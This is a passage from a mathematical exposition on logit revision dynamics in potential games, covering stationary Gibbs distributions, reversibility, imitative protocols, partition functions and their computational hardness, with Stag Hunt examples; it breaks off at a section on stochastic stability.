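Let $x$ and $y = x + (e_j - e_i)/N$ be neighbouring states, so that the population gets from $x$ to $y$ when one agent switches from $i$ to $j$. Apart from that agent, the population is the same in both states. An $i$-player who revises at $x$ asks what each strategy would pay against these $N-1$ others, and so does a $j$-player who revises at $y$. Both compare the payoffs

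$$\pi_k = F_k\bigl(x + \tfrac{1}{N}(e_k - e_i)\bigr), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n,$$

and both have the same logit denominator, $D = \sum_k \exp(\pi_k/\eta)$. In this list $\pi_i = F_i(x)$ and $\pi_j = F_j(y)$. The clock that rings at $x$ belongs to an $i$-player with probability $x_i$, and the clock that rings at $y$ belongs to a $j$-player with probability $x_j + 1/N$. The transition probabilities are therefore

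$$P_{xy} = x_i\,\frac{\exp(F_j(y)/\eta)}{D}, \qquad P_{yx} = \bigl(x_j + \tfrac1N\bigr)\frac{\exp(F_i(x)/\eta)}{D}.$$

The denominators cancel when we divide one by the other. The difference in payoffs is the agent's gain from switching, which equals the change in potential:

$$\frac{P_{xy}}{P_{yx}} = \frac{x_i}{x_j + 1/N}\,\exp\left(\frac{f^N(y) - f^N(x)}{\eta}\right).$$

It remains to explain the fraction in front. When one agent moves from $i$ to $j$, the multinomial weight changes by the factor

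$$\frac{(Nx_i)!\,(Nx_j)!}{(Nx_i - 1)!\,(Nx_j + 1)!} = \frac{Nx_i}{Nx_j + 1},$$

which is the same fraction. The formula in the theorem therefore gives $\mu_y/\mu_x = P_{xy}/P_{yx}$, which is detailed balance. For states that are not neighbours, both transition probabilities are zero and the condition holds trivially. A distribution that satisfies detailed balance is stationary, and under the logit rule there is only one stationary distribution, so the theorem follows.

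In the table for the four hunters, all-Hare has stationary probability 0.460 and the state with one stag hunter has 0.249. From all-Hare, the next revision produces a stag hunter with probability 0.119. From the state with one stag hunter, that agent revises next with probability 0.25 and then picks Hare with probability 0.881, so the population returns to all-Hare with probability 0.220. The moves between the two states balance, because $0.460 \times 0.119$ and $0.249 \times 0.220$ are both about 0.055, so each move occurs at about 5.5 per cent of revisions.

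The multinomial weight comes from the random choice of who revises, not from payoffs. Popular strategies have more players who might leave, so if players choose new strategies without regard to popularity, the population tends towards an even mixture. The exponential appears because the payoff gains along a path of switches add up to a difference in potential, while the probability ratios multiply. The proof also requires players to revise one at a time. If two revised at once, each would be responding to a strategy that the other might be about to abandon.

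### The distribution over named players

The same result follows from a distribution that Blume found for games among named players. Let $V(s)$ be the potential of the strategy profile $s$. At each step one player, drawn uniformly, revises by the logit rule. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2018), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, write out the transition matrix: a move that changes only player $p$'s strategy has probability $1/N$ times $p$'s logit probability of the new strategy, and a move that changes two or more players' strategies has probability zero. Blume observed that in any potential game this process is reversible, as *Dynamics in congestion games* (2017) recounts. Its stationary distribution is

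$$\nu(s) = \frac{\exp(V(s)/\eta)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(V(s')/\eta)}.$$

Physicists call this distribution a Gibbs measure. The potential corresponds to minus the energy of a system of particles, and the noise level to the temperature.

We can show that $\nu$ is stationary without checking detailed balance. Suppose that the profile has distribution $\nu$. Given the other players' strategies $s_{-p}$, player $p$ plays strategy $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(V(a, s_{-p})/\eta)$. Player $p$'s payoff differs from $V$ by a term that depends only on $s_{-p}$, which cancels when we normalise, so this conditional probability is exactly the logit choice probability. A revising player therefore replaces its strategy with a fresh draw from the conditional distribution, which leaves the distribution of the whole profile unchanged. Statisticians use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw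 from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly.

To get from profiles to population states, we group all profiles with the same number of agents playing each strategy. When the agents are interchangeable, $V$ has the same value, $f^N(x)$, at every profile in group $x$. The group contains $N!/\prod_k (Nx_k)!$ profiles, so its total probability is this multinomial weight times $\exp(f^N(x)/\eta)$, divided by $K^N$, the sum of $\exp(V/\eta)$ over all profiles. Grouping also preserves the Markov property, because from any profile in group $x$, the chance that the next revision turns an $i$-player into a $j$-player is $x_i$ times the logit probability, whichever agents are the $i$-players.

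With four hunters there are 16 profiles and five states. Each profile with exactly two stag hunters has probability $e^{-3}/2.175$, or 2.3 per cent, and the six such profiles together have the 13.7 per cent shown in the table. The most likely profile always maximises the potential, but the most likely state may not, because a state with lower potential may contain many more profiles.

The formula for the distribution over profiles, $\nu(s)$, also holds when players have different payoffs or different strategies, and when players on a lattice interact only with their neighbours. In such games the population shares do not determine the potential, so the formula for $\mu_x$ doesn't apply. Auletta and colleagues propose the stationary distribution of logit revision as a solution concept because, unlike Nash equilibrium, it is unique in every game.

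### Only potential games are reversible

The theorem has a converse: if logit revision with clever evaluation is reversible, then the game has an exact potential. The proof uses a criterion due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which decides whether a process is reversible without reference to its stationary distribution. An irreducible Markov process is reversible if and only if, for every closed path of states, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions:

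$$P_{x_1x_2}P_{x_2x_3}\cdots P_{x_mx_1} = P_{x_1x_m}\cdots P_{x_3x_2}P_{x_2x_1}.$$

The converse needs only one half of the criterion, that reversible processes satisfy this equation. This follows from multiplying together the detailed balance equations for each step of the path, since each stationary probability appears once on each side and cancels. Pistone and Rogantin (2012), in *The algebra of reversible Markov chains*, point out that detailed balance and the cycle condition are both equations between two products, and use this to describe all reversible processes algebraically.

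Now let the population go round a closed path under logit revision with clever evaluation. The proof of the theorem showed that, at each step,

$$\frac{P_{xy}}{P_{yx}} = \frac{\text{multinomial weight of } y}{\text{multinomial weight of } x}\cdot \exp\left(\frac{\text{gain of the agent who switches}}{\eta}\right),$$

and up to this point the argument used no potential. Around the whole path the multinomial weights cancel, because the population returns to its initial state. What is left is the exponential of the sum of the gains, divided by $\eta$. If the process is reversible, this must equal one, so the gains must sum to zero around every closed path, which means that the game has an exact potential.

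Since $\eta$ only divides the sum, a process that is reversible at one noise level is reversible at all of them.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors with self-matching, the gains sum to $6/N$ around the cycle of four switches that ruled out a potential, so the process is $\exp(6/(N\eta))$ times as likely to go round that cycle forwards as backwards. With $\eta = 0.25$, this ratio is 1.27 for 100 agents and about 400 for four. Adding 10 to Paper's payoff and 20 to Scissors' gives the game an ordinal potential but leaves the ratio unchanged, so an ordinal potential is not enough for reversibility.

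A weighted potential is not enough either if players have the same noise level but different weights. The process is reversible again if commuters who mind each minute of delay twice as much also have twice the noise, because their gains divided by their noise are then the same as everyone else's.

Reversible processes are rare when there are more than two strategies. Sandholm wrote that the only known examples in evolutionary game theory were potential games in which agents use logit choice or an imitative version of it.

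The cycle condition also shows that the exponential in the choice rule is no accident. Consider any rule under which the ratio of the probability of a switch to the probability of its reversal depends only on the gain. Write this ratio as $R(a)$ for a switch that gains $a$. Reversing a switch changes the sign of the gain and inverts the ratio, so $R(-a) = 1/R(a)$ and $R(0) = 1$. With three or more strategies, we can choose a potential for which the gains around a four-step cycle are $a$, $b$, $-(a+b)$ and 0. The process satisfies the cycle condition only if

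$$R(a)\,R(b)\,R(-(a+b))\,R(0) = 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad R(a+b) = R(a)\,R(b).$$

The only continuous solutions are exponential functions. A rule of this kind is therefore reversible in every potential game only if its ratios have the form $\exp(a/\eta)$. Two-strategy games do not impose this restriction, because the population can return to an earlier state only by retracing its steps.

### What changes under simple evaluation

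Under simple evaluation, an $i$-player at $x$ compares the payoffs $F(x)$, while a $j$-player at the neighbouring state $y$ compares the payoffs $F(y)$. These lists differ, so the logit denominators no longer cancel. Write $D(x) = \sum_k \exp(F_k(x)/\eta)$. The ratio of transition probabilities becomes

$$\frac{P_{xy}}{P_{yx}} = \frac{x_i}{x_j + 1/N}\cdot\frac{D(y)}{D(x)}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{F_j(x) - F_i(y)}{\eta}\right).$$

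The theorem's formula therefore fails in general. The problem is the exponent, which combines payoffs at two states incorrectly and so differs from the agent's actual gain, $F_j(y) - F_i(x)$. The denominators alone do not make the process irreversible, because the factors $D(y)/D(x)$ cancel around any closed path.

In some important games the exponents still add up to zero around every closed path. When agents meet at random, with self-matching, and play a game with symmetric matrix $A$, the process is reversible under simple evaluation with stationary probabilities proportional to

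$$\frac{N!}{\prod_k (Nx_k)!}\;D(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\Bigl[\tfrac12 N\,x'Ax - \tfrac12\sum_k A_{kk}x_k\Bigr]\right).$$

This formula has an additional factor $D(x)$ compared with the one for clever evaluation, and its last sum has the opposite sign. Congestion games are also still reversible. Each driver judges a new road by its delay before joining it, so the sum of delays starts from an empty road rather than from a road with one driver.

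In other potential games, the process does become irreversible. Suppose that four agents choose among strategies 1, 2 and 3, arranged in a circle so that 3 comes before 1. An agent's payoff is 1 if two of the other three agents play the same strategy and the third plays the strategy just before that one, and 0 otherwise. No agent can affect its own payoff, so a constant function is an exact potential. Clever agents know that their choice doesn't affect their payoff, so they choose uniformly and the process is reversible.

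Simple agents respond to what each strategy earns now. When two agents play 1, one plays 2 and one plays 3, only strategy 2 earns anything, so revising agents favour it. If an agent switches from 1 to 2, only strategy 3 earns anything, and if an agent then switches from 2 to 3, only strategy 1 does. A switch from 3 to 1 restores the original state. At $\eta = 1$, each of these three switches has probability 0.288 and its reversal has probability 0.106. The circuit is therefore about 20 times as likely as its reverse, which violates the cycle condition.

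Simple evaluation also requires a payoff for strategies that nobody plays. Without self-matching, the formula for Stag's payoff gives −1 when there are no stag hunters, although no agent can earn −1. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, notes that only the payoffs of strategies in use are meaningful. Clever evaluation avoids this problem because the agent always evaluates a strategy at a state in which the agent itself uses it.

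With two strategies, the states lie on a line, so the process is reversible under either kind of evaluation, but the probabilities may be quite different. If the four hunters use simple evaluation and value Stag at 0 when nobody hunts stag, all-Hare has a probability of 57 per cent instead of 46, and all-Stag has 1.3 per cent instead of 6.2. A hare hunter who sees a lone stag hunter earn nothing does not consider that joining in would give both of them a partner.

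The difference between clever and simple evaluation matters less in a large population. When payoffs are smooth, one switch changes them by an amount of order $1/N$, so the choice probabilities under the two converge. For the Stag Hunt with 100 agents, self-matching and $\eta = 0.25$, all-Hare has probability 96.3 per cent under clever evaluation and 96.7 per cent under simple evaluation. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, study how fast the probabilities of unlikely states shrink as the population grows, and their results are the same for both kinds of evaluation. These results require only that the limiting game have a potential, not the finite games that approach it.

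The probability of a very unlikely state can still differ by a large factor between clever and simple evaluation. In the same example, all-Stag is about $e^{-194}$ times as likely as all-Hare under clever evaluation and about $e^{-202}$ times as likely under simple evaluation. The gap between the exponents stays at 8 as the population grows, but it becomes negligible relative to the exponents themselves, since each additional agent lowers both by 2.

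### Other rules with the same distribution

The proof of the theorem used very little about the logit rule. It required only that, when two agents face the same payoffs $\pi$, the probability of switching from $i$ to $j$ divided by the probability of switching from $j$ to $i$ is $\exp((\pi_j - \pi_i)/\eta)$. Sandholm defines a family of rules with this property, the direct exponential protocols:

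$$\rho_{ij}(\pi) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\psi(\pi_i,\pi_j)/\eta\bigr)}{d_{ij}(\pi)}, \qquad \psi(\pi_i,\pi_j) - \psi(\pi_j,\pi_i) = \pi_j - \pi_i, \qquad d_{ij} = d_{ji}.$$

The denominators cancel because they are the same in both directions, and the condition on $\psi$ turns the remaining exponent into the payoff gain. Every rule in the family therefore has the stationary distribution in the theorem, although agents may respond to payoffs in quite different ways:

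| $\psi(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ | What the exponent responds to |
|---|---|
| $\pi_j$ | The payoff of the new strategy |
| $-\pi_i$ | The payoff of the current strategy: agents leave when they are doing badly |
| $\tfrac12(\pi_j - \pi_i)$ | The difference between them |
| $\max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0)$ | The size of an improvement, but not of a loss |
| $\min(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0)$ | The size of a loss, but not of an improvement |

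The logit rule has $\psi = \pi_j$ and the usual sum of exponentials as its denominator. Sandholm and Staudigl describe a variant, pairwise logit, in which the agent picks one other strategy at random and applies the logit rule only to that strategy and its current one. The agent then needs to know two payoffs instead of $n$. The denominator is $(n-1)\bigl(\exp(\pi_i/\eta) + \exp(\pi_j/\eta)\bigr)$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ does not change it, so the rule belongs to the family.

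The last row of the table gives the Metropolis rule when the denominator is $n-1$. Physicists have long used this rule to simulate systems of particles. The agent picks another strategy at random, always switches if it pays at least as much, and otherwise switches with probability $\exp(-\text{loss}/\eta)$. In the four-hunter example, a hare hunter at all-Hare switches to Stag with probability 0.119 under logit and 0.135 under Metropolis, and a lone stag hunter switches back with probability 0.881 under logit and 1 under Metropolis. The ratio of the first probability to the second is $e^{-2}$ under both rules, so the long-run shares of time are identical, although the population approaches them at different speeds.

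Long-run data on how often a population visits each state therefore cannot distinguish between the rules in this family. An observer would have to watch individual switches.

### Imitation and committed agents

Agents often learn about strategies by seeing others use them. Under an imitative protocol, a revising agent meets someone at random and decides whether to copy that person's strategy. Sandholm defines imitative exponential protocols by multiplying the direct exponential protocols by $x_j$, the share of agents who play the new strategy. This rule alone does not make the process irreducible, because agents cannot copy a strategy that nobody plays.

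Sandholm solves this problem by adding committed agents, who play one strategy and never revise. They represent the people in any interaction who never reconsider their strategy because the interaction matters little to them or they are too busy with other things. With at least one committed agent playing each strategy, revising agents can always copy any strategy, so the process is irreducible.

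Let there be one committed agent for each of the $n$ strategies, in addition to the $N$ ordinary agents. The state $x$ and the payoffs depend only on the ordinary agents. A revising $i$-player can meet $N + n - 1$ others, of whom $Nx_j + 1$ play $j$. The probability that the next revision is by an $i$-player who meets a $j$-player is therefore

$$x_i \cdot \frac{Nx_j + 1}{N + n - 1}.$$

At the neighbouring state $y$, there are $Nx_j + 1$ ordinary $j$-players and $Nx_i - 1$ ordinary $i$-players, to which we add one committed $i$-player. The probability that a $j$-player revises and meets an $i$-player is

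$$\frac{Nx_j + 1}{N} \cdot \frac{Nx_i}{N + n - 1},$$

which is the same number. The effects of who revises and whom they meet cancel exactly, and only the payoff gain is left in the ratio of transition probabilities. Sandholm thus obtains a stationary distribution without the multinomial weight:

$$\mu_x = \frac{1}{\kappa^N}\exp\bigl(f^N(x)/\eta\bigr),$$

where $\kappa^N$ is the sum of the exponentials over all states. Under direct choice, popular strategies lose more players simply because more agents play them. Under imitation, they also attract more players because more agents see them, and the two effects offset each other.

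The next table compares the two distributions for four agents at $\eta = 1$, in the Stag Hunt and in a game whose two strategies always have equal payoffs.

| Agents playing Stag, or the second strategy | Stag Hunt, direct | Stag Hunt, imitative | Constant payoffs, direct | Constant payoffs, imitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | 73.0% | 6.25% | 20% |
| 1 | 24.9% | 9.9% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 3.6% | 37.5% | 20% |
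| 3 | 9.2% | 3.6% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 6.25% | 20% |

In the Stag Hunt, imitation moves probability from the mixed states to the uniform ones. All-Stag becomes a local peak, as its higher potential would suggest, because the state with three stag hunters is no longer weighted by its four arrangements. The odds between all-Stag and all-Hare remain $e^{-2}$ to one, because each has only one arrangement and so their multinomial weights were already equal.

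When payoffs are constant, so is the potential, and any differences in probability between states come entirely from how agents find their strategies. Under direct choice, each agent in effect tosses a fair coin at every revision, so the number playing the second strategy has a binomial distribution. Under imitation, all states are equally likely. These two distributions differ more as the population grows. Among 100 agents, the share playing the second strategy is between 40 and 60 per cent about 96 per cent of the time under direct choice, but only 21 per cent under imitation.

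The uniform distribution depends on having exactly one committed agent per strategy. With two per strategy, constant payoffs and four ordinary agents, the five states have probabilities in the ratio 5 : 8 : 9 : 8 : 5. As the number of committed agents increases, a revising agent meets mostly committed agents, so the chance of seeing each strategy depends less on what the ordinary agents do. The distribution then approaches the binomial one, and the multinomial weight returns.

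## What does the normalising constant do?

The normalising constant $K^N$, which makes the stationary probabilities add up to one, cancels when we compare two states:

$$\frac{\mu_x}{\mu_y} = \frac{\prod_k (Ny_k)!}{\prod_k (Nx_k)!}\,\exp\left(\frac{f^N(x) - f^N(y)}{\eta}\right).$$

Absolute probabilities depend on $K^N$, and the ratios alone can be misleading about them. In a Stag Hunt with 100 agents at $\eta = 1$, where each agent meets only the other 99, the potential is 0 at all-Hare and −50 at all-Stag, so all-Hare is $e^{50}$ times as likely. But because all-Hare has potential 0 and only one arrangement, its probability is $1/K^N$, or about 1 in 10 million. The population almost never visits either state. It spends most of its time in states with around 20 stag hunters, which have a lower potential than all-Hare but far more arrangements.

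Long-run averages, such as the expected number of stag hunters, also require $K^N$, because they weight each state by its absolute probability.

### Derivatives

Write $\beta = 1/\eta$, so that $\beta$ rises as noise falls. Each term of $K^N$ depends on $\beta$ only through $\exp(\beta f^N(x))$, and differentiating this brings down a factor $f^N(x)$. Therefore

$$\frac{d \log K^N}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{K^N}\sum_x \frac{N!}{\prod_k (Nx_k)!}\, f^N(x)\, e^{\beta f^N(x)} = E[f^N].$$

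The first derivative of $\log K^N$ is the expected potential. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{d^2 \log K^N}{d\beta^2} = E\bigl[(f^N)^2\bigr] - E[f^N]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f^N).$$

Because a variance cannot be negative, the expected potential never decreases as noise decreases. For the four hunters in the earlier table, $K^N = 1 + 5e^{-2\beta} + 10e^{-3\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the expected potential is −1.31 and the variance is 1.59, so increasing $\beta$ by 0.1 should raise the expected potential by about $0.1 \times 1.59 \approx 0.16$. The exact value at $\beta = 1.1$ is −1.15.

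We can also differentiate with respect to payoffs. Suppose a sponsor pays every stag hunter an extra $\theta$. The potential then rises by $\theta$ for each stag hunter, and the derivative of $\eta \log K^N$ with respect to $\theta$ is the expected number of stag hunters. The second derivative is the variance of that number divided by $\eta$, so a subsidy always raises the expected number. With four players, a subsidy of 0.1 raises it from 1.05 to 1.21.

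### The variational formula

We can also write $\log K^N$ as the solution of a maximisation problem. Let $q$ be any probability distribution over strategy profiles, and let $S(q) = -\sum_s q(s)\log q(s)$ be its entropy. Then

$$\log K^N = \max_q \left\{ \frac{E_q[V]}{\eta} + S(q) \right\},$$

and the only maximiser is the stationary distribution $\nu(s) = \exp(V(s)/\eta)/K^N$.

To prove this, take logarithms in the definition of $\nu$ to get $V(s)/\eta = \log K^N + \log \nu(s)$. Substituting this into the braces gives

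$$\frac{E_q[V]}{\eta} + S(q) = \log K^N - \sum_s q(s) \log\frac{q(s)}{\nu(s)}.$$

The last sum is the relative entropy of $q$ with respect to $\nu$. It is never negative, because $\log t \le t - 1$, and it is zero only when $q = \nu$.

In the long run, logit revision therefore balances high potential against high entropy, where $\eta$ is the weight on entropy in units of payoff. No agent aims at this balance, since each responds only to its own payoffs.

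With a single agent, the formula describes the logit rule itself. An agent who gets 2 from Hare and 0 from Stag at $\eta = 1$ picks Hare 88 per cent of the time and earns 1.76 on average. The entropy of its choice is 0.37, which added to the average payoff gives $\log(e^2 + 1) = 2.13$. In the model where payoff shocks generate the logit rule, 2.13 is the agent's average perceived payoff from the strategy it picks. The entropy is the average shock to that strategy, which is positive because the agent tends to pick strategies with favourable shocks.

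### How much potential does noise cost?

Let $V^*$ be the highest potential of any profile. A distribution that puts probability one on a profile with this potential has zero entropy, so the variational formula gives $V^* \le \eta \log K^N$. At the maximiser $\nu$, the formula says that $\eta \log K^N = E_\nu[V] + \eta S(\nu)$. There are $n^N$ profiles, so the entropy is at most $N \log n$, its value when all profiles are equally likely. Together these give

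$$V^* - E_\nu[V] \;\le\; \eta\, S(\nu) \;\le\; \eta N \log n.$$

The loss per agent is at most $\eta \log n$ for any game and population size. With two strategies, this bound is $0.69\,\eta$. In the four-agent Stag Hunt at $\eta = 1$, the highest potential is 0, so the total loss is 1.31, which is below the bound of $4 \log 2 = 2.77$.

Adding agents does not remove the loss. Suppose agents don't affect one another, and one strategy pays $g$ more than each of the others. Each agent then loses

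$$\frac{g\,(n-1)}{e^{g/\eta} + n - 1}$$

on average, which does not depend on $N$. If $g$ is very small, mistakes are common but cheap, and if it is very large, they are costly but rare. The worst case lies in between. With two strategies, it is a loss of $0.28\,\eta$ at $g = 1.28\,\eta$. With a thousand strategies, it is $4.4\,\eta$, against a bound of $6.9\,\eta$. Large strategy sets are therefore costly in practice as well as in the bound.

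At very low noise, the entropy bound is much too pessimistic. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) instead uses the gap $\Delta$ between the highest potential and the next highest. Every profile below the maximum is at most $e^{-\Delta/\eta}$ times as likely as one at the maximum, so the loss shrinks exponentially as noise vanishes. For the four hunters, $\Delta = 2$. At $\eta = 0.25$, the entropy bound is 0.69 and the gap bound is 0.015, while the true loss is 0.0035. However, the gap bound has to account for up to $n^N$ profiles, so if the gap stays the same as the population grows, the bound is useful only when noise falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

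### The imitative counterpart

When agents imitate and each strategy has one committed agent, the multinomial weight disappears and the normalising constant is $\kappa^N = \sum_x \exp(f^N(x)/\eta)$. The same argument applies, with states in place of profiles. Entropy is now at most the logarithm of the number of states, so

$$\max_x f^N(x) - E[f^N] \;\le\; \eta \log \binom{N+n-1}{n-1} \;\le\; \eta\,(n-1)\log(N+1).$$

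This bound grows only logarithmically with the population size, so the loss per agent tends to zero. The following table shows the total loss in the Stag Hunt at $\eta = 1$, without self-matching.

| Agents | Protocol | Loss of potential | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Direct | 1.31 | 2.77 |
| 4 | Imitative | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 100 | Direct | 34 | 69 |
| 100 | Imitative | 0.32 | 4.6 |

Under direct choice, the loss per agent is about a third at both population sizes. Under imitation, the total loss is smaller for 100 agents than for four, because a population at all-Hare has few stag hunters to copy.

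*Dynamics in congestion games* achieves the same effect with a different change to the model. Shah and Shin keep the ordinary logit rule but let each agent revise at a rate inversely proportional to the share of agents playing its strategy. The idea is that people with an unusual strategy are quicker to check whether it is a good one. Every strategy in use then comes up for revision equally often, which cancels the multinomial weight, and the normalising constant is again $\kappa^N$.

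Their bound on the loss is also better than the one from counting states when noise is high. The states within some fixed distance of the maximiser make up at least a certain fraction of the grid, whatever the population size, and if the potential per agent is smooth, its value at all of them is close to the maximum. Comparing $\kappa^N$ with the uniform distribution over these states replaces the logarithm of the number of states in the bound with the logarithm of one over that fraction. Noise can therefore grow in proportion to $N$ while the loss per agent stays small. Under standard logit revision, noise that grew in this way would push the population to an even mixture of strategies, regardless of payoffs.

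*Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) extends the result to populations with several types of agent, which may differ in their strategies and payoffs. The bound allows noise roughly inversely proportional to the number of types, so the guarantee is weak if nearly every agent is different.

### Growth with the population

By Stirling's approximation to the factorials, the multinomial weight of state $x$ is $e^{NH(x)}$, up to a factor that grows or shrinks no faster than a power of $N$. Since $f^N$ is roughly $Nf$, each term of $K^N$ is roughly

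$$\exp\Bigl(N\Bigl[\frac{f(x)}{\eta} + H(x)\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most that term times the number of states, which is at most $(N+1)^{n-1}$. After we take logarithms and divide by $N$, powers of $N$ contribute nothing in the limit. This is Laplace's method for approximating sums, and it gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\log K^N \;\to\; \max_x \left\{\frac{f(x)}{\eta} + H(x)\right\}$$

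if $f$ is continuous and $f^N/N$ converges to it uniformly. Multiplying by $\eta$ turns the right side into the maximum of the logit potential, whose maximisers attract the stationary distribution in a large population. For $\kappa^N$ the entropy term is absent, and the limit is $\max_x f(x)/\eta$.

In the Stag Hunt at $\eta = 1$, the function to maximise is $\tfrac32 x^2 - 2x + H(x)$. Its maximum is 0.160, at $x = 0.196$. The exact value of $(\log K^N)/N$ is 0.194 for four agents and 0.161 for 100, so the limit is a good approximation even in a fairly small population.

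A small error in the growth rate can produce a large error in $K^N$. With 100 agents, $e^{0.160 \times 100}$ is about 9 million, while the true value is 10.1 million. The factors that Laplace's method discards here affect exact probabilities but not the exponential rate.

### Computing the sum

When agents are interchangeable, the sum has one term per state. For a fixed number of strategies $n$, the number of terms is a polynomial in $N$ of degree $n-1$. The sum is manageable with two or three strategies, but with ten strategies and 100 agents it has trillions of terms, which is too many to manage.

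Some games allow a shortcut. Suppose 100 drivers choose among ten parallel roads, so that the payoff to each road depends only on its own traffic. The potential is then a sum with one part for each road, and we can add roads one at a time. Let $Z_r(m)$ be the normalising constant for $m$ drivers who use only the first $r$ roads, and let $\phi_r(j)$ be the part of the potential due to $j$ drivers on road $r$. Then

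$$Z_r(m) = \sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, e^{\phi_r(j)/\eta}\, Z_{r-1}(m-j),$$

where $j$ is the number of drivers on the new road. The whole calculation takes fewer than 50,000 such terms.

If the agents differ, the population state may no longer determine the potential. With only a few types of agent, counting how many of each type play each strategy is enough, and the number of terms in the sum is still polynomial in $N$. But if agents occupy different places in a network and interact only with their neighbours, the potential may depend on the full strategy profile, in which case the sum has $n^N$ terms.

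A ring of agents is an exception. Konno and Ioannides, in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, compute the sum with the transfer-matrix method from physics. Let each agent in the Stag Hunt earn the average of its payoffs against its two neighbours. The potential is a sum over neighbouring pairs, to which a pair of hare hunters contributes 0, a mixed pair −1 and a pair of stag hunters −½. Put the exponentials of these numbers, each divided by $\eta$, into a matrix:

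$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & e^{-1/\eta} \\ e^{-1/\eta} & e^{-1/(2\eta)} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight of a profile is a product of entries of $W$, one for each neighbouring pair. Adding up over the strategies of one agent is the same operation as multiplying two copies of the matrix. After going round the ring, we get

$$K^N = \operatorname{trace}(W^N) = \lambda_+^N + \lambda_-^N,$$

where $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are the eigenvalues of $W$. At $\eta = 1$ they are 1.220 and 0.386. Two numbers thus replace a sum that has $2^{100}$ terms for 100 agents.

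### Networks and the Ising model

On a general network, two-strategy games of this kind are equivalent to the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. The two strategies correspond to the two directions in which an atom can point, and $K^N$ is the partition function. Players prefer to match their neighbours in the ferromagnetic case, as in a coordination game, and to differ from them in the antiferromagnetic case, as when shops prefer to sell something that neighbouring shops don't.

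Computing the normalising constant exactly is infeasible in general, even when neighbours want to match. *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models* (2012) lists the problem as #P-complete. *The Ising Partition Function* (2017) explains that a fast algorithm for such a problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in #P, a very broad class of counting problems, and most researchers think this is impossible.

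Approximating the constant is easier than computing it exactly. The usual goal is a randomised algorithm that gets within a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the right answer with probability at least 2/3, in time polynomial in the size of the network and $1/\varepsilon$. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found such an algorithm for the ferromagnetic case in 1993. It works on every network and at every noise level, even when all agents have the same bias towards one strategy. If the biases can differ between agents, the problem becomes at least as hard as #BIS, another counting problem for which no efficient approximation was known at the time, according to *Computational thresholds for the fixed-magnetization Ising model* (2021).

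When neighbours want to differ, even approximation is hard. The entropy bound shows why. Let each agent earn 1 for every neighbour who plays the other strategy, so that the potential is the number of links between agents who differ. Its maximum $C$ is the size of the network's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to find. By the variational formula,

$$C \;\le\; \eta \log K^N \;\le\; C + \eta N \log 2.$$

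At $\eta = 1/N$ the upper limit is $C + 0.69$. Since $C$ is a whole number, even a rough approximation to $K^N$ would reveal $C$. *Polynomial-time approximation algorithms for the antiferromagnetic Ising model on line graphs* (2020) therefore gives efficient approximations for a class of networks on which the maximum cut is easy to find. In these networks, each agent represents a link of another network, and two agents are neighbours if their links share an endpoint.

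The difficulty also depends on noise. If no agent has more than $d \ge 3$ neighbours, a deterministic algorithm approximates $K^N$ efficiently when noise is above a threshold. The 2012 paper proves that no efficient approximation exists below the threshold unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP. The threshold is the noise level below which an agent's choice, in an infinite tree where everyone has $d$ neighbours, still depends on the choices of agents arbitrarily far away. In the game just described, the threshold for $d = 3$ is $\eta = 1/\log 3$, or about 0.91.

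### Simulation

Simulation avoids computing $K^N$ because each revision requires normalising over only $n$ numbers, one for each strategy, instead of $n^N$. The share of simulated time spent in each state estimates its stationary probability, and averaging the potential over time gives an estimate of $E[f^N]$. The simulation must run longer when convergence is slower.

Simulations can even be used to estimate $K^N$. At $\beta = 0$ every profile has weight one, so $\log K^N = N \log n$. Since the derivative of $\log K^N$ is the expected potential,

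$$\log K^N(\beta) = N \log n + \int_0^\beta E_b[f^N]\, db,$$

where $E_b$ is the average when $1/\eta = b$. We can estimate the integral by running simulations at several noise levels. For the four hunters, the expected potential is −2.5 at $b = 0$, −2.05 at $b = 0.5$ and −1.31 at $b = 1$. Simpson's rule applied to these three values gives $K^N \approx 2.168$, compared with an exact value of 2.175.

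The hardness results still apply. If simulations were fast for every network and noise level, they would give an efficient approximation to $K^N$, which would in turn give the maximum cut. But a simulation need not follow the agents' revision process, and other methods of drawing from the stationary distribution may be much faster.

Kleer (2021), in *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games*, draws how many drivers use each route, then assigns the drivers to routes at random. Kleer proves that sampling is efficient at every noise level on extension-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly placing networks side by side or adding one road in series. The proof requires the potential to have a discrete form of convexity, which fails even when two pairs of parallel roads are joined end to end.

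## How do population size and noise decide which states are stochastically stable?

Under the logit rule, the stationary distribution gives every state positive probability, so it does not single out one state as the prediction. Game theorists get a sharper prediction by letting the noise vanish, the population grow, or both. They call a state stochastically stable if it keeps positive probability in the limit. Which states are stable can depend on the limit taken, so a claim of stochastic stability is incomplete unless the limit is specified.

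### Vanishing noise in a fixed population

Fix $N$, let $M$ be the highest value of $f^N$, and write $W(x)$ for the multinomial weight. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of the stationary distribution by $\exp(M/\eta)$ gives

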